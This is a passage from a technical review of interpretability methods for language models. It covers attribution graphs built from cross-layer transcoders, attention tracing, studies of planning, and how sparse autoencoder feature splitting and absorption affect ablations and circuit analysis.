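where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins all the decoder vectors of latent $i$ end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes close to counting active latents.

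On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the whole chain into latents in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to read but can hide steps that the model takes. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

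### From the model to its replacement

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the reconstructions $\hat y^\ell$ gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers and runs on its own intermediate results, so errors can build up from layer to layer. With the largest dictionary, the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the researchers kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not carry over to ordinary text.

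Because a stand-in that differs from the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining any particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the error $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ at every layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from each earlier one, and the denominators used to normalise activations, at their values from that run.

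The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly because its error terms correct whatever the transcoders get wrong. Even a very poor transcoder would give an exact match, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same steps.

Freezing makes the computation between latents linear. The only nonlinear functions left are those of the latents themselves, so the input to each latent (before its threshold) is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this property to find circuits with one forward and one backward pass.

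### A graph with three nodes

An attribution graph has a node for each active latent at each token, and nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The weight of an edge is the activation of its source times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, V_{s \to t}, \qquad V_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^\top J^{\ell}\, w_t$$

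The sum covers every layer that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. For each such layer $\ell$, the matrix $J^\ell$ maps the vector that $s$ writes there to its contribution to $t$'s input. This matrix is the sum of all linear paths between the two points, through the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen attention patterns.

In a simple example, a model has three layers, a two-dimensional residual stream and a single token. We ignore normalisation, so $J^\ell$ is the identity. A "Texas" latent in layer 1 has activation 2. It writes $(1, 0)$ to the first MLP's output, $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the second's, and nothing to the third's. A "say Austin" latent in layer 3 has encoder vector $(1, 1)$ and a threshold of 1, and it writes $(0, 0.5)$. No other node contributes, and the logit for "Austin" is the second coordinate of the final vector.

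| Edge | Virtual weight | Source activation | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | (1.5, 0.5) · (1, 1) = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "say Austin" → logit | (0, 0.5) · (0, 1) = 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| "Texas" → logit | (1.5, 0.5) · (0, 1) = 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The logit is 3, of which 1 comes directly from "Texas" and 2 comes through "say Austin". Halving the activation of "Texas" halves everything downstream, so the logit falls to 1.5. If the activation is reduced to 0.4, however, "say Austin" receives only 0.8, which is below its threshold, so it switches off. The logit is then 0.2 instead of the 0.6 that a linear prediction gives. The edges are exact for the activations on this prompt, but large edits can move the model out of the range where they apply.

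### Pruning

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To cut it down, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along all possible paths. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

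In the example, the edges into the logit become 1/3 from "Texas" and 2/3 from "say Austin", and the one edge into "say Austin" becomes 1. "Say Austin" therefore has an influence of 2/3, and "Texas" has an influence of $1/3 + 1 \times 2/3 = 1$. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then prunes the edges in a similar way.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. On an acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes, which accounted for 70% of the input to the important nodes. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and accounted for 87%. These percentages come from the graph's edge weights rather than from ablating the missing nodes, so they are not comparable with the circuit faithfulness that Marks and colleagues measured. Taking absolute values also means two large contributions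 that cancel out both count as influential.

### Supernodes and the acronym circuit

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles, so the researchers group these by hand into "supernodes". For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three latents are active on the word "Digital" and respond to it in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they form one supernode.

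The simplified graph has three main paths, one for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word promote latents for saying its first letter in the right position, and these promote a "say DAG" group of latents and the output. Other latents represent that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there.

To test this account in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every activation in one supernode at a time, with attention patterns frozen. Suppressing a word's latents also suppressed the matching letter latents. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicts. An effect at the first step of a path is almost guaranteed, because the edit and the edge use the same weights, so the informative results are those further downstream. The researchers also chose the range of layers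 where editing each supernode had the largest effect on the output, so the test is better at showing that an effect exists than at measuring its size.

Grouping latents into supernodes is the most subjective part of the method. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents by their decoder vectors or by their connections, and found that no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the work of forming and labelling supernodes. When the question is narrow enough, a fixed rule can group the latents, such as collecting every latent that promotes a given word.

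### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

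The graph contains two routes to the "say Austin" latents. In the two-step route, "Dallas" latents promote "Texas" latents, which promote "say Austin". A parallel route runs from the word "capital" through a "say a capital" group to "say Austin". The researchers grouped the latents into supernodes and labelled them before running any interventions. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" latents weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

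Lindsey and colleagues ran a stricter test using a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Its graph has the same shape, with California in the position of Texas. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents on the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" latents from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This result is better evidence than a drop in the probability of "Austin", which almost any damage to the model could cause. The labels predicted a specific wrong answer, and the original model produced it. The swap doesn't show how much of the unedited answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The researchers also chose the strength of the edit, and some swaps with places other than US states needed stronger edits.

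Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as successes chosen from a larger set, and estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some failures come from error nodes. On a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal. Other failures come from latents that matter because something has switched them off, since the graph includes only active latents unless a researcher adds others by hand.

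### Connections that hold on every prompt

Part of each virtual weight does not depend on the prompt. For two latents at the same token, the path through the residual stream alone has a fixed weight, which is the dot product in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula (summed over layers for a cross-layer transcoder). Researchers might hope to read a model's general algorithms from these fixed weights without running the model.

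The obstacle is interference. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so latents that are never active together can still have large weights between them. Ameisen and colleagues tried scaling each weight by how often the two latents are active together:

$$V_{ij} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

Here $i$ is the source and $j$ the target, and the averages are taken over a large body of text. The correction removed many connections that made no sense, but some connections with tiny weights then ranked near the top, so the ranking depended heavily on the averages. The correction also misses inhibition, because a latent that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time as it.

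The raw weights were easier to interpret when the researchers restricted them to latents active on sums of two numbers below 100. One latent in Haiku responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it feeds latents for sums that end in 5. Separate latents estimate the sum's rough size. On 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6.

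### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head computes scores that determine where each token attends, then copies information between tokens according to those scores. Attribution graphs trace the copying but treat the scores as fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on attention.

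The graph sometimes omits the whole explanation for an answer. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

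Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap four months later. Before the model turns scores into an attention pattern, a head's score is a product of the activation $h_q$ at the token that attends and the activation $h_k$ at the token it might attend to. If SAEs write both as sums of latents, the score splits into one term for each pair:

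$$h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{q}\, z_j^{k}\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

With 100 active latents on each token, one head has 10,000 pairs of latents for each pair of tokens, so the researchers look at the largest terms. They also record how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents on "Sally", but only where those heads compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend more to tokens with active "correct answer" latents. The researchers suppressed those latents on option B and injected them on A or C. The effect on the model's answer supported the explanation.

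The number of routes through successive attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents, so the extended method places SAE latents at every layer to keep each edge one layer long. SAEs do not replace the MLPs, so effects through an MLP are again estimated from gradients, and these estimates may hold only near the given prompt. The method also explains attention scores one pair of tokens at a time, although a token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) instead presents an interactive tool for examining how individual heads behave across many texts.

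### Open tools and the study of planning

Training the dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on an H100 (a data-centre GPU) for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents on Gemma-2-2B, and over 3,800 hours for one with 5 million on the 9-billion-parameter version. Most outside researchers use dictionaries that others have released. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library that builds, prunes and displays attribution graphs from such dictionaries and runs interventions on them. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open work, and people can use it without writing code through the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for working with cross-layer transcoders at scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to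 models that take images as well as text, using one transcoder per layer, and still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

The most extensive study on open models so far concerns planning. Lindsey and colleagues had found that, after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activates latents for "rabbit" before it writes the next line, which ends with "rabbit". When they injected latents for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time and changed the rest of the line to fit. They found such latents in only about half of the poems they examined.

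In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word (forward planning) and causes the model to prepare for it with suitable earlier words (backward planning). In their simplest task, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably. Its graphs contain "accountant" latents that feed latents for saying "an".

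Ablating the planning latents made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the latents' activations by five on failed examples made the models much better at it. Neither edit had much effect where the answer was "a", the more common article. Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the edits with all other latents frozen, to test whether the planning latents promote "an" directly because the "accountant" direction overlaps with the direction for "an". The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning latents hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other latents, which supports the edge in the graph.

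On rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models gave a different result from Haiku. Latents that fire near the end of the second line make these models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound from there. A graph with frozen attention cannot show that step, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it separately. When they replaced the rhyme latents at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhyming. But the models had not chosen the preceding words to set up the new rhyme, since they were just as likely to reach it from the original wording as from the wording they produced under the edit.

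So these models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning. The comparison with Haiku is loose, because the Haiku study edited latents for whole words, while Hanna and Ameisen edited latents for sounds. Hanna and Ameisen also found latents for specific upcoming words, but only in a small minority of couplets. When they steered with these latents in ordinary prose, the larger models sometimes built a fitting phrase around the word, such as "in the night".

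## Why does a latent stay silent where its label says it should fire?

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, but these texts don't show where it fails to fire. For example, the top examples for latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, don't show that it fails to fire on "short".

Some misses reflect how sparse the SAE is. Chanin and colleagues compared first-letter latents across Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In SAEs with a low L0 (the average number of latents active on a token), these latents seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer of the right words but fired on more of the wrong ones. No SAE matched a linear probe. Splitting and absorption also cause latents to miss particular inputs.

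### Splitting

Splitting occurs when several narrow latents in one dictionary divide up a concept that a single latent covers in another, usually smaller, dictionary. Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023, and one of their examples was a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for base64 digits, one for base64 letters, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text.

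Chanin and colleagues found a simple case in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone who found only latent 7657 might label it "starts with L", but it would stay silent on "lion". Chanin and colleagues don't consider such a split harmful in itself. Whether one latent or two would be more useful depends on the question. Both latents are easy to recognise, a person can state the rule that divides them, and together they cover the concept.

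To detect splits, they train a probe on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For "N", no extra latent raised it much. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

### How the loss rewards absorption

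Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" as a direction $u$ and "is the word short" as a direction $v$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" always starts with S, so the activation is $u + v$ on "short" and $u$ on other S-words. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, but another dictionary does the same job more cheaply:

| Code for "short" | Active latents | Reconstruction | L1 cost |
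|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $u$ at 1, $v$ at 1 | $u + v$ | 2 |
| Absorbed | $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ at $\sqrt2$ | $u + v$ | about 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the absorbed code. On other S-words, both dictionaries use the $u$ latent and incur a penalty of 1.

The "starts with S" latent has to switch off on "short" to reduce the sparsity penalty. An encoder vector of $u - v$ achieves this, since its dot product is $1$ with $u$ and $1 - 1 = 0$ with $u + v$. The decoder direction is still $u$, so the latent writes the general concept whenever it is active. The encoder contains an exception that the decoder does not show.

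The gain in sparsity depends on a hierarchy in which the child concept ("short") never occurs without the parent ("starts with S"). If the child's direction $v$ sometimes occurred alone, a dictionary with only $u$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ could not reconstruct it, because activations can't be negative.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, gave a general version of the argument. If the parent has size $a$ and the child size $b$, the plain code costs $a + b$ and the absorbed code $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is always less. The SAE can also move only a fraction $\alpha$ of the parent into the child's latent, at a cost of

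$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \sqrt{\alpha^2 a^2 + b^2}$$

With $a = b = 1$, the cost is 2 for no absorption, 1.62 for half and 1.41 for all of it. It falls all the way, so training can move towards absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. (Chanin and colleagues' earlier proof does not fix the length of the absorbed direction, so its cost falls from 2 to 1, but the conclusion is the same.)

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but Jin and colleagues show that they also favour absorption. The absorbed code uses one latent where the code without absorption uses two. Because TopK fixes the number of active latents, this leaves room for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error.

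The same arithmetic explains splitting. Every L-word starts with either a capital or a lower-case letter, so an SAE can build "starts with L" into a latent for each, without a general latent. When only some instances of a concept have their own latents, the general latent remains but doesn't fire on those instances. Jin and colleagues therefore treat splitting and absorption as one problem. The two are quite different for a person reading labels, though, because nobody would guess from the label that the latent makes an exception for "short".

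### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They chose four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and made each input by adding up whichever directions were present. Direction 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three in 5%. They then trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty.

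When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then let direction 1 occur only together with direction 0, while keeping direction 1's overall frequency at 5%. After this change, the latent for direction 0 fired only when direction 1 was absent, and the latent for direction 1 wrote the sum of the two directions. The other two latents still recovered their directions perfectly. Direction 0 was always present when direction 1 was, so its latent's failure to fire in those cases came entirely from training.

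Full absorption requires the parent and the child to have a fixed ratio. When the researchers let the parent's size vary slightly, they got partial absorption:

| Parent present at | Child present at | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child latent that always adds about 0.78 of the parent direction (since $1.27^2 \approx 1^2 + 0.78^2$), with the parent latent supplying the rest. The parent latent is then active on some child inputs, but far more weakly than it should be when the parent feature is present.

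Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. Even when the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 in the child's presence. A variant of the TopK SAE trained on similar data with 12 directions also showed clear absorption.

### Can any optimal dictionary keep a hierarchy?

A toy experiment leaves open whether better training would have found the plain code. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that every optimum of the L1 loss must satisfy, whatever the data. He assumed an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for each input, so the results do not depend on the weaknesses of real encoders.

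One condition concerns the inputs on which a given latent is off. The other latents' activations on those inputs are normalised by subtracting each latent's mean and dividing by the size of its lowest resulting value, so that −1 means "off". The negatives of the cosines between the given latent's direction and the other latents' directions must be a weighted average of these normalised activations.

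This condition is almost impossible for a strict hierarchy to satisfy. Whenever the parent latent is off, the child latent is off too, so the child's normalised activation is always −1. The cosine between their directions must then be 1, so parent and child must have the same direction. Dorrell summarises this by saying that no optimal latent turns on only when another is active. Absorption replaces the hierarchy with two latents that are never active together, which can satisfy the condition.

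Dorrell argues that a large dictionary with latents for digits and letters in base64, but none for base64 in general, is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept, because the SAE would split the concept into narrower latents even if the model had it. Real SAEs met the conditions of his theory on their training data but increasingly failed them on less similar data, so the theory describes SAEs best on data close to what they were trained on.

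*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows how to turn a dictionary without absorption into one with it. The construction scales down a general latent's encoder until the latent no longer fires on the case that activates it least, then adds a new latent for that case. The proof shows only that such a dictionary exists, but if training does something similar, the exceptions would depend on small differences in activation strength, which might explain why they look arbitrary.

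Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's inputs from all others. They conclude that splitting latents into narrower ones cannot always produce exact matches, especially where a latent has to separate a child concept from the rest of its parent concept.

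### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt with several S-words and recorded the most important latents on each one. Latent 6510, from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, was active on every S-word except "short". A probe trained on the model's activations correctly classifies "short" as starting with S, so the activations do contain that information.

Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the residual stream.

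Ablating latent 1085 on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. This doesn't show which part of 1085 matters, because its direction presumably carries the word's meaning as well as its first letter. The researchers therefore removed the component along the probe direction (the S component) from 1085 and repeated the ablation. The second ablation removed everything 1085 writes except the S component, and it no longer had a significant effect.

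Together, the two ablations are good evidence that the spelling information on this word passes through the S component of a latent whose label mentions only the word "short". They cover only one word in one SAE, so Chanin and colleagues also needed a way to count such cases.

### Counting cases by ablation

Their first metric automates the "short" experiment. For each letter, it finds the main latents, including any that result from a split. It then looks for words on which all the main latents are silent although the probe gives the right answer, and estimates the effect of ablating each active latent with integrated gradients. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions: its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 logit. The absorption rate is

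$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Including the split latents keeps the metric from counting an ordinary split as absorption. For example, a capital-L latent's silence on "lion" isn't counted as absorption if the lower-case latent fires. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and report that any lead between 0.5 and 3 logits would have worked as well.

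The metric is conservative by design. It misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely silent, and it misses cases where two or more latents share the parent direction. It also stops working in later layers. By about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, attention has copied the first letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating a latent on the word has little effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything.

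### Counting cases by projection

*SAEBench* replaced the ablation with a measurement that works at every layer. It calculates how much of the probe direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction. With $p$ for the probe direction and $d_i$ for a latent's decoder direction, both of length 1, the contribution is $c_i = z_i\, d_i \cdot p$. If the main latents contribute less than the activation itself contains, the score for that word is

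$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} c_i}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

The projection score detects partial and shared absorption, which the ablation metric misses. In the second row of the toy table, the parent latent contributes 0.22 of the parent direction and the child latent about 0.78. The projection score is 0.78, but the ablation metric would miss this case because the parent latent is active.

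The score doesn't check whether the model uses the contributions. The default settings also make it easy for a latent to count as absorbing, because they set no minimum for its cosine similarity or its share of the probe direction, and no limit on how many latents can count. Suppose the main latent contributes 6 units of the S direction to an activation, and fifty unrelated latents each contribute 0.06 because their directions happen to overlap slightly with the probe's. Together the fifty contribute 3 units, so the word gets a score of 3/(6 + 3), or 0.33, even though no latent has taken over from the main one.

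### How common is it?

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both L1 and TopK designs. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied a lot by letter, and showed no obvious pattern by layer.

*SAEBench* found similar trends with the projection score in over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Absorption increased as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, whose training objective is meant to keep general latents. SAEs with an L1 penalty had the most absorption. Raising L0 reduced it, but the earlier comparison of first-letter latents suggests this is a poor solution, because latents in SAEs with a high L0 fire on more of the wrong words.

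*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a 2026 blog post by Jakub Dvořák with public code, gives first-letter absorption rates for Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The rate averaged 3.2%, and was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445. These rates are about a third of those in *SAEBench* for SAEs of the same type, so figures from different dictionaries are hard to compare.

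### Beyond the first letter

Almost all the evidence on absorption comes from tasks about the first letter of a word. These tasks are convenient because every word has a correct label and the model can answer with a single token. In a post about their original study, Chanin and colleagues listed as limitations that it used only one model, one SAE design and one task. Their later experiments addressed the first two limitations by testing other models and designs.

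Dvořák applied both metrics to other properties. The curve for last letters had the same shape as the curve for first letters, though this is still a spelling task. The metrics disagreed when the property was whether a word has a capital letter. The projection metric detected absorption on 12% of words, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation metric detected none in 727 words on Gemma-2-2B or 273 words on Gemma-2-9B.

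The larger model answered the capitalisation task correctly 91% of the time, and the ablation metric still detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither poor task performance nor a metric that fails at that layer explains the zeros for capitalisation. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents and that the projection metric overstates absorption on this task.

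The two metrics disagree, but this does not establish which one is wrong. The ablation metric counts only cases with one dominant latent, so it would also return zero if several latents had absorbed capitalisation together. Dvořák's projection metric is not exactly the *SAEBench* score, because it counts a word only when one latent dominates, whereas the *SAEBench* formula adds up all the contributions. The 12% comes from only 130 words, and its confidence interval slightly overlaps that of the random directions. Dvořák notes that capitalisation was the only property outside spelling with enough words for a proper test.

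Tests on artificial data with known concepts could settle part of this. Chanin (2026) used such data to audit *SAEBench* in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The data contain 10,880 concepts arranged in trees, where a child occurs only if its parent does. Chanin found serious faults in two of the benchmark's scores, including the automated version of SHIFT. The audit left out the absorption score because that score is meant to diagnose one specific failure, so its accuracy on known hierarchies is still unclear.

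Another way to handle the lack of labels is to look for absorption without choosing a concept first. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a LessWrong post, compares pairs of latents that never fire together. If ablating each latent in a pair has a similar effect on a second SAE's latents, the two may write the same hidden parent direction. The method fails if the second SAE has absorbed the same concept in the same way.

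Hierarchies of meaning, such as fruit with its children apple, banana and pear, are a more natural test than spelling. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied such families, but they use "absorption" for a nearly opposite outcome, in which the dictionary keeps the parent direction and loses the differences between the children. They work out when this is cheaper under a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. Suppose that $k$ children are present at once, and each consists of the shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Separate latents for the children give no error and cost $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is therefore cheaper when

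$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five.

SAEs trained on artificial data switched from one code to the other close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In real SAEs for Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues compared how closely decoder directions matched the parent and the children of each family. On held-out families, the differences followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. However, they had abandoned their preregistered measure because it depended mainly on family size, and had chosen a different replacement for each layer. Their test also measures decoder directions rather than which latents fire, so it can't show whether a general "fruit" latent is silent on "banana" as 6510 is on "short".

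## What do splitting and absorption do to ablations and circuits?

Ablating a latent changes nothing on inputs where it doesn't fire, so if the latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature, ablating it won't reveal the feature's effect there. A circuit search that averages over many prompts can hide this gap completely.

### One word in ten

Suppose a model uses the same mechanism to recognize that each of ten words starts with S. Earlier layers write an S direction that later layers read, raising the logit for "S" by 4 relative to the other letters. Without that direction, the difference is 0. In the dictionary, a "starts with S" latent fires on nine of the words. On the tenth, "short", a latent for that word fires instead and writes both the S direction and the word's meaning, as latent 1085 does in Gemma-2-2B.

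| Edit | Effect on each of the other nine words | Effect on "short" | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the "starts with S" latent | −4 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Ablate the "short" latent | 0 | −4 | −0.4 |
| Ablate both | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A search that keeps latents with an average effect larger than 0.5 finds the "starts with S" latent and drops the "short" latent. With everything else ablated, this circuit scores 4 on nine words and 0 on "short", an average of 3.6 out of 4. The circuit doesn't explain how the model spells "short", but its faithfulness is 0.9, far above the 0.21 of the circuits that Marks and colleagues made small enough to read.

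A lower threshold helps only up to a point. A latent that carries the direction on one word in $n$ has an average effect of $4/n$, so even at a threshold of 0.1, which Marks and colleagues used for some of their circuits, the search would drop it if the test had more than 40 words. If splitting produced ten latents that each carried the S direction on a different one of ten words, each would average 0.4, and a search with a threshold of 0.5 would return an empty circuit even though the model uses the direction on every word.

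Testing a single prompt can also mislead. Someone who tested only "short" would find that ablating the "starts with S" latent does nothing, and might conclude that the model spells this word without the S direction. That would be a false negative, because the model uses the direction even though the latent is inactive on this word.

Sometimes, though, a zero effect is correct. In their study of concepts as sets of inputs, Zhang and colleagues looked at words that a letter's main latent missed. They counted a missed word as absorbed only if another latent fired instead, and only 19% of the missed words met this criterion. For Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", absorption accounted for 1 miss in 84, because the model encodes the first letter of these verbs weakly.

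When absorption occurs, it can involve many latents. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed words. Completing a first-letter circuit could therefore mean adding dozens of latents, each with a tiny average effect.

### What researchers have measured

The evidence is direct for single latents, because both the "short" experiment and the absorption rate of Chanin and colleagues depend on ablations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the "short" experiment supports absorption "for one latent in one dictionary".

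The claim that absorption damages circuits is mostly inferred. Chanin and colleagues warned that a circuit may need many more latents than expected, but they did not search for circuits or compare circuits with and without absorption. The ten-word example shows how absorption could damage a circuit, but not how often this happens in real ones.

One symptom would be a circuit that changes from prompt to prompt although the model's mechanism does not. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this kind of change. They found a circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ prompts, took the units that appear in at least half of these circuits as the task's circuit $S$, and computed

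$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

In the ten-word example, the circuit for nine of the words is the "starts with S" latent, and the circuit for "short" is the "short" latent. The task's circuit contains only the "starts with S" latent, so reuse is 0.9. With a separate latent for every word, reuse would be 0, even though the model does the same thing on all ten words in both cases.

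Li and Subramani tested Gemma-2-2B on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, with 1,000 prompts for each. Reuse of attention heads and whole MLPs was between 91% and 100% on every task. Reuse averaged 17.3% for Gemma Scope latents and 9.4% for individual MLP neurons. Latent reuse was highest on addition, at 41%, and was between 2% and 5% on Boolean logic and the two sets of science questions. When they required a latent to appear in three quarters of the circuits, reuse did not exceed 8.4% on any task.

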